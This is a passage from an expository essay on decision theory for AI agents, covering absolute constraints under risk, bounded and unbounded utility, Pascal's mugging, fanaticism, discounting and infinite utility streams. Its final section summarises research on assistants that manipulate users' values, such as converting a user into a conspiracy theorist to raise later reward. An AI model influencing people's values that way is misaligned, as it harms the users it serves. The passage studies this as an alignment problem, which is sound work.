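Leila has to stay at home, and would have to even if the visit were worth a million units. If she could choose only between the roads, she would give up 40 units of value to avoid an extra risk of one in 100 million. Her father would count only if two options carried *exactly* the same risk, which almost never happens, so the first priority decides nearly every choice.

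Baron and Leshner point out a similar problem for public decisions. If a government averages what people would pay to save a forest, and one person reports an infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. If two people report infinite values for different things, the method gives no decision.

The last column of the table shows what happens if Leila uses a large finite penalty instead. She takes the main road, but still wouldn't kill anyone for a benefit worth less than 100 million. Raising the penalty above 4 billion would reproduce the strict ranking of these three options. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler reward like this may be enough in a known, fixed environment. But a smaller difference in risk would require a larger penalty, so no single penalty works in every environment.

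### Ignoring small risks

Perhaps Leila should ignore any risk of killing someone if it is below a threshold, such as 1 in a million. All three options fall below that threshold, and she drives to the hospital on the main road. Or she could say that her rule forbids only deliberate killing, so road accidents don't count. But the problem of uncertainty returns when she doesn't know whether a deliberate act is the kind her rule forbids.

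The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used such a case in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. An absolutist might allow this if the skier means to kill them and forbid it if he is innocent. Suppose the absolutist's rule permits shooting when the chance of innocence is below 5%, and this skier's chance is 4%. A second skier threatens ten other people and has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shot on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the rule forbids shooting both, even though that just means firing the same two shots.

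An absolutist could reply that the second shot becomes wrong after the first. But then which group of ten survives depends on which skier she deals with first, and two people with one rifle each could save both groups. The threshold also becomes a limit on a whole series of acts. If the series is her whole life, she may one day reach the limit, and after that even driving to the hospital would be wrong.

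In a 2008 reply to Jackson and Smith, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argued that the duty not to kill is owed to each person separately. On their view, an absolutist should add up the risks she imposes on one person but not risks to different people. Each skier faces only a 4% chance of wrongful death, so she may shoot both. This removes the inconsistency, but if she shoots a thousand such skiers, she should expect to kill about 40 innocent people without ever breaking her rule. Baron and Leshner make the general point that applying a policy repeatedly turns a probability into a frequency. People accept something like this for driving, where each trip seems permissible even though it is practically certain that some trips will kill, but it is harder to accept for deliberate shootings.

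The reply also does not resolve the threshold's conflict with independence. With a 5% threshold, an agent prefers a valuable option with a 4% risk of killing an innocent person to a less valuable option with no risk. If each option is then given a 3% chance of being replaced by one that is certain to kill that person, the risks become about 6.9% and 3%. Only the second option is now below the threshold, so the agent's preference reverses. An agent with a threshold therefore violates both continuity and independence.

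A large finite penalty keeps both axioms and lets Leila visit her father, although very large finite values cause other problems when their probabilities are tiny. A finite penalty also means that enough minor harms can outweigh a death. If the penalty is 100 million for a death and 1 for a headache, sparing slightly more than 100 million people a headache justifies letting someone die.

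## Can a bounded utility function count every life equally?

If Leila gives each death a penalty of 100 million, a thousand deaths are a thousand times worse than one, and there is no limit to how bad the total can be. Many formal models rule this out by assuming *boundedness*, which means that utilities lie between a fixed lowest and a fixed highest number. This assumption conflicts with the common moral view that each further life saved, or each further victim of torture, matters exactly as much as the last. If each life adds the same amount *c* to an agent's utility, *n* lives add *nc*, which passes any fixed limit once *n* is large enough.

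### Where the bound comes from

Savage's axioms require a bounded utility function, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms don't if lotteries have only finitely many outcomes. Savage's acts can have infinitely many possible results, and without a bound some would have infinite expected utility, which his axioms rule out. The post *Utility need not be bounded* accepts that the bound follows from Savage's axioms and proposes different ones. Every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies these, and so do some agents with unbounded utilities.

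In reinforcement learning, the bound usually comes from limited rewards and discounting. If no reward is above 1 and *γ* = 0.9, the return can't be more than 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to other utility functions over histories, but require them to be continuous, which here means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility. They also allow only finitely many actions and percepts, so there are finitely many histories of any given length. If that length is large enough, whatever happens afterward changes utility by less than 1, so utility is bounded.

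Proofs that an agent can learn usually assume bounded utility too. They show that the agent's *regret* is limited, meaning how much less utility it obtains than an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Without the bound, one mistake in an unlikely environment could lose more utility than all the agent's other mistakes combined.

For an agent that considers every computable environment, dropping the bound can make expected utility meaningless. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for an agent that gives an unknown environment a number, gets a number back and cares only about the number it gets back. The agent gives some probability to every computable environment that fits its past observations. These probabilities can't shrink faster than some computable function, a condition that AIXI's weights meet.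 The proof has four steps:

1. List all programs in order, and let *B*(*j*) be the largest number that any of the first *j* programs returns for the input the agent is considering. No computable function stays above *B* forever, because some short programs produce enormous numbers.
2. For each *j*, take the program that returned *B*(*j*) and build an environment from it. The new environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, then returns a number whose utility is at least *B*(*j*) in size.
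3. This environment is only slightly harder to describe than the program. Its probability is therefore at least 1/*q*(*j*), where *q* is a computable function.
4. *B*(*j*) is at least *q*(*j*) for infinitely many *j*, so infinitely many terms in the expected utility have a size of 1 or more. A sum like that never settles on a number.

It follows that if this agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities are well defined exactly when the function is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that choose between policies and judge the results by what they perceive. De Blanc lists four ways to avoid undefined expected utilities. The agent could consider fewer environments, care about something its perceptions don't determine, have an uncomputable utility function, or have a bounded one. He thinks the last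 may be the simplest.

### An extra million lives

Let *n* be the number of people who ever live well, and let *u*(*n*) = *n*/(*n* + 1 billion). More people are always better under this function, but *u* never reaches 1:

| People already living well | Utility so far | Gain from a million more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.000999 |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 0.000250 |
| 100 billion | 0.990 | 0.000000098 |

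An extra million lives counts about 1/10,000 as much in the last row as in the first. This drop does not depend on whether the lives resemble one another, so it differs from caring less about exact copies of the same experience.

The same formula with a minus sign gives strange results for torture. Ten billion victims have a utility of −10/11, or about −0.91. A 90% chance of a trillion victims and a 10% chance of none has an expected utility of about −0.90. The agent therefore prefers the gamble, even though it has 90 times as many expected victims. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) are especially sceptical of a lower bound on value, because each further year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad than the one before.

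Someone who distinguishes utility from moral value could hold that every life has the same value, and use a bounded utility function only because she is cautious about risk to the total. When she knows the results of her options, she then makes the same choices as someone who simply counts lives. But her caution has to be extreme. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a coin toss decides between happiness and misery. One option gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, but an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years take her very close to the upper limit of her utility function, she may have to choose the first option to avoid the extra second.

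Her attitude to risk also changes with the size of the numbers. If nobody else lives well, she prefers a 60% chance of two million good lives to one million for certain. But when both numbers of lives are multiplied by 10,000, she prefers 10 billion for certain to a 60% chance of 20 billion. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that if each life has the same value, multiplying every outcome's value by the same number shouldn't change which option is better.

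The bound hardly matters in most everyday choices, though. With 100 billion people living well, saving five lives is still almost exactly five times as good as saving one, because *u* is nearly a straight line over such a short range. The bound matters when the number of lives at stake is comparable to the total, when the agent weighs lives against another good, or when it doesn't know the total.

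### Ancient Egypt and other galaxies

Suppose a planner can give two billion people good lives for certain, or take an even chance of giving them to five billion:

| People who lived well in the past | Gain from two billion for certain | Expected gain from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.417 |
| 100 billion | 0.00019 | 0.00023 |

She should choose the certain option if nobody lived well in the past, and the gamble if 100 billion people did. So she may have to consult historians before deciding, even though she cannot affect the past. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology Objection. Philosophers first used it against the view that we should raise *average* well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child today depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about distant galaxies that we can neither affect nor contact.

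The problem is worse when the past is uncertain. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the historians of a utopia report that life has long been good but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that nobody lived well, and that otherwise 100 billion people did. One policy would create a million good lives if the official history is true. A second would create 100,000 if the conspiracy theory is true. On average, the first creates 999,000 lives and the second creates 100. But with *u*(*n*), the second has a slightly higher expected utility, because each life counts much more if the past was terrible.

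If the planner counted only lives still to come, people would drop out of her total as time passed, and further lives would count for more again. So she could abandon a plan without having learned anything new.

### A ticket with no fair price

An agent with an unbounded utility function also has problems. The oldest example is the St Petersburg lottery, from the eighteenth century. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected prize (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8 and so on). There are infinitely many possible results, so the expected prize is infinite.

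Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally. A version of the lottery that stops after *n* tosses is worth $*n* to her. The full lottery is better than any of these shorter versions, so it is worth more than any finite sum. But it always pays a finite sum, so it must be worth less than any prize that is better than every finite sum. No prize could therefore be exactly as good as the full lottery, even if we invented new prizes with infinite values.

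Suppose Lin already has a ticket, and a stranger across town offers her another one, based on a different coin, plus $100 if she swaps. The trip costs $50, so she goes. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is worth more than $116 to her, so she goes home without swapping, $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, because any prize is finite. If she had foreseen this, she would have preferred to commit to the swap without hearing the result.

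Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, one option is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good given each possible answer to some question, even when the list of answers is infinite. With finite lists, this is close to the rule that Allais's choices break. The arguments against those choices, that they lead agents to waste money and refuse free information, also apply to Lin. Buchak and others who reject those arguments can also reject the infinite version. But someone who uses those arguments to defend expected utility theory has no obvious reason to excuse Lin.

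### How a lottery can be better than itself

The AI researcher Paul Christiano showed that the problem doesn't depend on expected utilities, or even on complete or transitive preferences. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, proves that no preferences over all lotteries meet three conditions:

- *Antisymmetry*: no lottery is both better and worse than another.
- *Unbounded utilities*: there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before.
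- *Dominance*: if we replace every part of a lottery with something better, the whole lottery gets better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

Saving 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on lives is a sequence of this kind for anyone who counts lives equally. The table shows a lottery over these numbers, together with a replacement for each of its results:

| Chance | Lives saved | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | Even chance of 0 or 1 |
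| 1/4 | 1 | Even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | Even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 | Even chance of 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement. For example, an even chance of saving three people is better than saving one for certain. By dominance, the new lottery is better than the old one. But both lotteries give a 1/4 chance of saving one person, a 1/8 chance of saving three, a 1/16 chance of saving nine, and so on. Both also give a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, since those chances in the new lottery add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The two lotteries are therefore the same, and the lottery is better than itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

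The problem gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of saving one life, a 1/4 chance of killing three people, a 1/8 chance of saving nine, a 1/16 chance of killing 27 and so on. If we pair the results in order, starting with the first and second, each pair is worse than doing nothing. If we leave the first result on its own and pair the rest in order, the first result and every pair are better than doing nothing. This contradiction requires only a weaker form of dominance, in which a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is itself better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utilities. For people who can't, he suggests no longer using probabilities to describe uncertainty, which is a much bigger change.

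### Muggers and devils

These contradictions arise only in lotteries with infinitely many results, but an unbounded agent can behave oddly even when there are only two. In a case that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward, such as using magic powers to save 10³⁰ lives. If you think there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth, his offer is worth 10¹⁰ expected lives, so you should pay even if the money would otherwise save somebody for certain. If you trust him less, he can promise to save more lives. An agent with the bounded function *u*(*n*) refuses, because no promise is worth more than 1, and a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of gaining 1 is worth much less than a single life.

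Avoiding the mugger has a price too. In Beckstead and Thomas's main example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers you a series of trades. Each multiplies the number of years by 10 and multiplies your chance of getting them by 0.999:

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
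| 12 | 10¹² | 98.8% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking such options must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. Under a *timid* ranking, a tiny loss of probability sometimes outweighs any gain in the payoff, however large. Under a *reckless* ranking, for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, some larger payoff at that probability is better. If a ranking isn't timid, a large enough payoff always makes the next small drop in probability worthwhile. A chain of such trades leads from a sure payoff to one with as small a probability as we like. If the ranking is also transitive, the last option is better than the first, so the ranking is reckless.

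The function *u* is timid if we apply it to years of happy life. After 12 trades, the payoff is a trillion years, which has a utility of 1000/1001, or about 0.999001. The next trade multiplies the probability by 0.999, and no payoff has a utility above 1, so the agent refuses the trade no matter how many years it offers.

The kind of caution Buchak's theory describes doesn't remove the choice. A payoff *y* with probability *p* is worth *r*(*p*)*u*(*y*), where *r* is the risk function. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a chance of 1 in 10²⁰ gets a weight of 1 in 10⁴⁰, so the mugger has to promise more. But as long as *r*(*p*) is above zero and *u* is unbounded, some promise is large enough.

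Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timidity is worse than it looks, because it can lead an agent to reject what seems like a clear improvement. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Somebody offers to change it so that 99% of wins save 10,000 people and the other 1% save 999. This seems clearly better. Each further change multiplies the main prize by 10 and takes one more person off the smaller one. After 1,000 changes in total, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and the smaller prize saves nobody. A timid agent may prefer the original raffle, and if its preferences are transitive, it must then reject at least one of the changes.

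### In defence of recklessness

Wilkinson defends a version of recklessness, which he calls *Fanaticism*, with a case named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000. Giving it to one charity would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other charity studies whether positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, could run simulated human minds. Donating to it has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson finds funding the research counterintuitive, but he thinks the alternatives to Fanaticism are worse. He also distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

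Besides the arguments about scale and ancient Egypt, he also argues that agents who reject Fanaticism often fail to rank two options the way they already know they would if they learned more. But Lin has a similar fault when her utility function is unbounded. She knows she will prefer her own ticket once she hears the result of the stranger's, yet she sets out to swap it. So this argument doesn't clearly favour either side.

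Beckstead and Thomas identify two more problems with recklessness. First, a reckless agent must violate either statewise dominance or the principle that one option is better than another if it is better than each of the other's possible results. Second, if the agent satisfies statewise dominance and transitivity, and prefers infinite payoffs to finite ones, it must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for certain. The donor would then fund the positronium research even if the same $2,000 could save a billion people. The problem arises for disasters too. On the view Russell describes in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, for every bad outcome there is a tiny chance of an extreme disaster that is even worse.

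The bounded agent seems to be the better model because its preferences are consistent over every lottery, including infinite ones, but it is a worse description of people who count lives equally. Most proposed fixes try to keep equal counting while avoiding the contradictions.

### Restricting the lotteries

The simplest fix is to allow only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, or only those with finite expected utility. Mixing any two allowed lotteries gives another allowed lottery, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms still make sense. This removes the contradictions by excluding the St Petersburg lottery and Christiano's, but it still allows the mugger's and the devil's offers, because each has only two possible outcomes.

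Keeping infinite lotteries out of an agent's beliefs is also hard. One reader of Christiano's post points out that a universal prior gives a reasonable probability to a St Petersburg lottery, because a short program can run one. The designer would have to remove such programs from the agent's hypotheses, and the agent could then never learn that it lived in a world one of them described.

Other readers suggest treating huge stakes as improbable in proportion to their size, so that a promise to affect 10³⁰ people starts with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Christiano replies that this may be a sensible view of how much one person's decision can affect, but not of how much value whole universes contain. If one decision could affect 10³⁰ people, there could also be 10³⁰ people making ordinary decisions like ours, and the total at stake would be just as large.

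### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. But any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years covers countless ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability, and an agent who ignored them all would think that chance worthless.

Beckstead and Thomas improve the proposal by having the agent ignore only the best and worst results of each option, up to some total probability, except to break ties. The agent then handles coin tosses normally and refuses the mugger. Close to the threshold, however, it considers only probability. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. The agent also still takes some long shots, since it would give up any sure payoff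 for an 11 in a million chance of a large enough one. And, like the absolutist with a 5% threshold for shooting skiers, it violates independence.

### Infinite values

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that bounding utility changes our values even in finite cases, since it rules out the view that an additional happy life has the same value however many others there are. He instead allows expected values to be infinite but different from each other by using the hyperreals, a number system that contains infinite numbers of different sizes. One of these, *ω*, corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, and 2*ω* corresponds to 2, 4, 6, … The St Petersburg lottery then has an expected value of about log₂*ω*. A half chance of a ticket has half that value, so an agent can compare the two, whereas ordinary infinity makes them equal.

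This value depends on the order of addition. Ord goes through the possible payoffs from smallest to largest, but adding up the contribution of each toss gives *ω*, which is much larger. Some other values depend on an arbitrary choice in the construction of the hyperreals that nobody can fully specify. Ord's numbers also violate continuity, or satisfy it only with infinitely small probabilities, because any ordinary chance of gaining *ω* beats a St Petersburg ticket. They don't make the agent less reckless. They also don't help Lin, because the ticket is still better than every prize it could pay. Christiano's contradictions also arise with hyperreal utilities.

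Russell and Isaacs show that an agent can satisfy their principle while ranking one good infinitely above another, as the mother ranks her child above money, so infinite differences in value don't cause these contradictions. The principle does rule out an endless sequence of options, each at least twice as good as the last. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) represents such infinite rankings with sequences of numbers compared entry by entry, in which every number is *bounded*. An agent under this restriction can still share the mother's priority, but can't give equal weight to an unlimited number of lives.

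### Choosing where to put the limit

Perhaps we shouldn't expect one rule to cover every case. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, Schwitzgebel (2024) replies to Beckstead and Thomas that people can set decision theory aside when huge values lead to paradox, just as they managed without it for most of history. This is reasonable advice for a person, who can fall back on judgement, but AIXI can only choose by expected utility. Its designer would have to specify when it should stop doing so and what it should do instead.

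The designer could also keep the bound but change the shape of the function, so that each life adds 1/10²⁰ to utility up to 10²⁰ lives and further lives add nothing. This function counts the first 10²⁰ lives exactly equally, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. But if the alternative is to save one life, an agent with this function gives the mugger what he wants whenever he promises 10²⁰ lives and the chance that he is honest is above 1 in 10²⁰. Lowering the limit to a trillion lives makes the agent harder to mug, but lives beyond a trillion then add nothing.

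One of Christiano's readers suggests that physics might supply the limit, because the part of the universe we can reach may be able to hold only a finite amount of information. There would then be only finitely many possible outcomes, and somebody certain of this could use a bounded function that counts every possible life equally, but few people can be certain of it. Even someone who was certain would have a limit so high that they would hand their wallet to a mugger who promised to fill the reachable universe with happy people, unless the chance that he was honest was astronomically small.

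## What do discounting and time consistency rule out?

Discounting makes endless futures manageable, but it also makes a person born in a hundred years count for less than a person alive today. People often justify this kind of discounting by appealing to time consistency, which means keeping to a plan unless you learn something new, but time consistency requires less than that.

### Why only one kind of discount keeps its plans

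In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) distinguishes two reasons a person might care about drinking champagne on 26 September. If they care because it is their birthday, the date matters as much to them in May as in August, but if they care because the date is close, it matters more as the day approaches.

Suppose a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is, and let *λ*(*d*) be the weight of a reward *d* days away. Today, the comparison between day 10 and day 11 depends on *λ*(11)/*λ*(10). When day 10 arrives, the same comparison depends on *λ*(1)/*λ*(0). The agent's preference is guaranteed to stay the same only if these ratios are equal, and the same goes for every other pair of neighbouring days. Each extra day must therefore multiply the weight by the same number *k*, which makes the discount rate constant. If *λ*(0) = 1, then *λ*(*d*) =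 *k*ᵈ.

Many people don't discount like this. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Hyperbolic* discounting, with *λ*(*d*) = 1/(1 + *κd*), can produce this reversal. Take Omar, who values every dollar equally and has *κ* = 0.2:

| When Omar chooses | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days ahead | 100/7 ≈ 14.3 | 110/7.2 ≈ 15.3 | Wait for $110 |
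| On the day | 100 | 110/1.2 ≈ 91.7 | Take $100 |

With a constant rate, he would wait on both occasions if his daily factor were above 0.909, and on neither if it were below.

If Omar foresees the reversal, Strotz suggests that he either bind himself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan that he will actually follow. Allais's choosers also depart from their plans, but they do so because of how they treat risk, and Omar faces no risk.

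Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow an agent's weights to change with its age. Let *d*ₜᵏ be the weight that an agent of age *k* gives to a reward at time *t*. They prove that the agent keeps its plans in every environment exactly when, for each *k*, some number *α*ₖ satisfies

*d*ₜᵏ = *α*ₖ*d*ₜ¹ for all *t* ≥ *k*.

As a time-consistent agent ages, it may rescale its weights on all remaining dates by the same factor, but it can't change their ratios. If the ratio between the weights on two dates did change, there would be a pair of rewards, one on each date, that the agent valued equally when young but not when older.

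An agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead fails this test badly. If it is offered a prize that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on for as long as it waits, it always plans to take the prize at the next step, so it never takes it. Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, do much less harm, and Lattimore and Hutter also prove a limit on the resulting loss.

An agent is time-consistent if it counts every year equally up to a fixed date and ignores everything afterwards, or if it counts every year equally forever and its totals stay finite. Time consistency therefore doesn't require favouring the present. Equal concern runs into conflict when the future is endless, because equal weights then add up to infinity. *A Model-Free Universal AI* lets its agent use many sequences of weights, but requires each sequence to have a finite sum.

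### Twenty-one lives for one

With a discount factor of 0.97 a year, a life a century from now has a weight of 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048, so one life today counts as much as about 21 lives in a hundred years, or about 440 in two hundred. Small changes in the rate make a large difference over such periods. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) gives figures from Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber, in which a one-dollar investment has to return about $16 after 200 years to be worthwhile at a rate of 1.4%, and $206 at 2.7%.

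A planner who values everyone equally can still give less weight to future benefits because they may never reach anyone, for example if there is a 3% chance each year that humanity dies out. But discounting happiness merely because it comes later excludes Henry Sidgwick's view that when a person lives makes no difference to how much their happiness matters.

An example from Lauwers shows what a planner who lacks that value may do. A society can harvest a forest gently and get a utility of 0.25 in every period forever. Or it can let the forest grow for *n* periods at a utility of 0.1, cut it at full speed for *n* periods at a utility of 1, and get 0 forever after. With a discount factor of 0.97 per period, the second plan does best at *n* = 26. Its discounted average utility is then about 0.30, which is more than 0.25, so the planner destroys the forest.

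Tjalling Koopmans, who showed in the 1960s and 1970s that a few plausible axioms lead to discounting, found this kind of result uncomfortable but tolerable. He argued that a permanent gain for endless later generations could require a large sacrifice now, and called refusing that sacrifice "perhaps a pity, but not a sin". Kenneth Arrow likewise thought that treating generations equally could require the first to give up nearly everything. Lauwers replies that the argument assumes later generations will be no poorer than we are, and refusing looks worse if growth gives way to decline. Ord prefers to limit what morality demands, so that it would be *better* to benefit every future generation but still permissible to choose a large gain for our own. The ranking of outcomes then still reflects equal concern for every generation, while the account of what is permissible lets us favor our own.

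### Removing the discount

Without a discount, an endless future in which every generation has a utility of 1 and one in which every generation has 2 both add up to infinity. This problem arises even if we don't believe the future is endless. Ord points out that if the yearly risk of extinction is constant, but we think it equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some upper limit, the *expected* length of the future is infinite.

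Perhaps some other rule could treat generations equally. Two years before he described the doctor's coin toss, Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied which rankings of infinite futures must be impatient. Let a *stream* list the utility of each generation, between 0 and 1. The theorem he reported, and credited to Menahem Yaari, is that no complete and transitive ranking of streams meets three conditions:

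- *Finite anonymity*: swapping the utilities of two generations makes no difference.
- *Strong Pareto*: if one generation gains and none loses, the stream gets better.
- *Continuity*: a small enough change to every generation's utility can't cause a jump in the ranking. (This is a different condition from the continuity axiom for lotteries.)

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that dropping continuity doesn't help anyone who wants a utility function. No rule that gives each stream a real number satisfies the first two conditions, even if each generation's utility can only be 0 or 1. Their result implies Diamond's, because every complete, continuous ranking that satisfies strong Pareto has such a rule. The proof goes roughly like this:

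1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on. For each real number *z* between 0 and 1, let stream *A*(*z*) give generation *n* a utility of 1 if *r*ₙ < *z*, and 0 otherwise.
2. Let *B*(*z*) be the same stream with one generation raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, *B*(*z*) gets a higher number than *A*(*z*), which leaves a gap between the two numbers.
3. Take any larger number *z*′. *A*(*z*′) has all the 1s that *A*(*z*) has and infinitely many more. If the extra 1 in *B*(*z*) falls where *A*(*z*′) has a 0, swap it to a generation that has a 1 only in *A*(*z*′). By anonymity, the swap makes no difference. *A*(*z*′) still has more 1s, so its number is higher than that of *B*(*z*).
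4. The gaps for different values of *z* therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers.

A ranking without numbers can still treat generations equally. Under the *overtaking criterion*, stream *x* is better than stream *y* if, after some time, the running total of *x* stays above that of *y*. So (1, 1, 1, …) ranks above (0, 1, 1, …), though only one generation gains. But the criterion can't rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because their running totals are equal after every second generation. An agent that uses it has gaps in its preferences, as Nadia does. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no real-valued function preserves the criterion,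 so an expected utility maximiser has no real-valued utilities to weight by probability.

Ord values streams with hyperreal numbers instead. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) gets a value of *ω* and (0, 1, 1, …) gets *ω* − 1, and the method satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto. If one stream counts as better only when it has the higher value in every version of the hyperreals, the ranking is identical to that of the overtaking criterion. Picking one version would rank the pairs this leaves unranked, but nobody can fully specify one. William Zame, Luc Lauwers and Ram Sewak Dubey have shown that every ranking that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto is either incomplete or relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that an object exists without describing it. A designer therefore can't program a complete ranking with these properties, because nobody can describe one.

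Even valuing streams with hyperreals produces something like impatience. If the stream (1, 2, 3, …) starts one period late, it becomes (0, 1, 2, 3, …), which is worth *ω* less. Any method that satisfies strong Pareto must count this delay as a loss, because the delayed stream gives every generation 1 less than the original.

In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) weaken the Pareto condition instead, requiring a stream to rank higher only if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. They prove that a real-valued rule can satisfy both this condition and anonymity exactly when the set of possible utility levels has no subset ordered like the integers (…, −1, 0, 1, …). Such a rule therefore exists for a ten-point utility scale, but not when utility can take any value from 0 to 1.

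The rule ranks a stream higher if it has fewer generations at level 1. If two streams tie, it compares the numbers at level 2, then level 3, and so on. It satisfies time consistency and needs no discount. However, if infinitely many generations are at level 1, the other generations do not affect the ranking. The rule then treats a future in which every second generation suffers as exactly as bad as one in which every generation does. Someone who cares equally about every generation would surely prefer the overtaking criterion, which ranks the first future above the second but leaves some other pairs unranked.

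### Values that change

Even a consistent discount rate keeps a plan stable only if the agent's values stay the same. Some people hope their values will change. A student may want university to change what she cares about, and want her future self to act on the new values rather than on her old plan.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices such as whether to have a child. Someone who has never been a parent can't know what it will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she wants, so she can't simply rely on her present utilities. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that she use a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. This gives her a single utility function again, but she has to choose the weights, including the weight of a self she would rather not become.

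The problem gets harder when somebody else can influence the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change and an AI assistant can affect how. They use two small examples:

- Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the assistant shows him one, he gives that step −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives each later one +100.
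- Derek, whom they adapt from Derek Parfit's work, longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. The assistant can push him into it, but he will then hate the life and give each step −10.

They compare eight objectives for the assistant:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Over more than two steps, the assistant converts Bob |
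| Final reward | The person's at the end | It converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It locks in the views he starts with, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the assistant | It can't help him improve on those views, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how his values develop | It often permits only inaction |
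| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step | It still favours clickbait, and the assistant can do less |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the assistant may still lead him away from it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version he could become | All of them must find the result no worse than inaction, so the assistant may do nothing |

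The last objective also requires the assistant to make any further change that benefits one version without harming another. It is the safest of the eight, but in Bob's case it allows nothing.

Expected utility theory doesn't rule out these objectives, since one can write most of them as utility functions over complete histories. However, people seem to want to change through reflection and experience but not through manipulation, and none of these objectives matches that. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story about the same numbers can make the assistant's influence look welcome, so the numbers must leave out something people care about, presumably how the change came about. The same researchers suggest letting reward functions judge the transitions between a person's states of mind. This again redescribes the objective, and the modeller would have to know which transitions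 are legitimate.

### Combining the patient and the impatient

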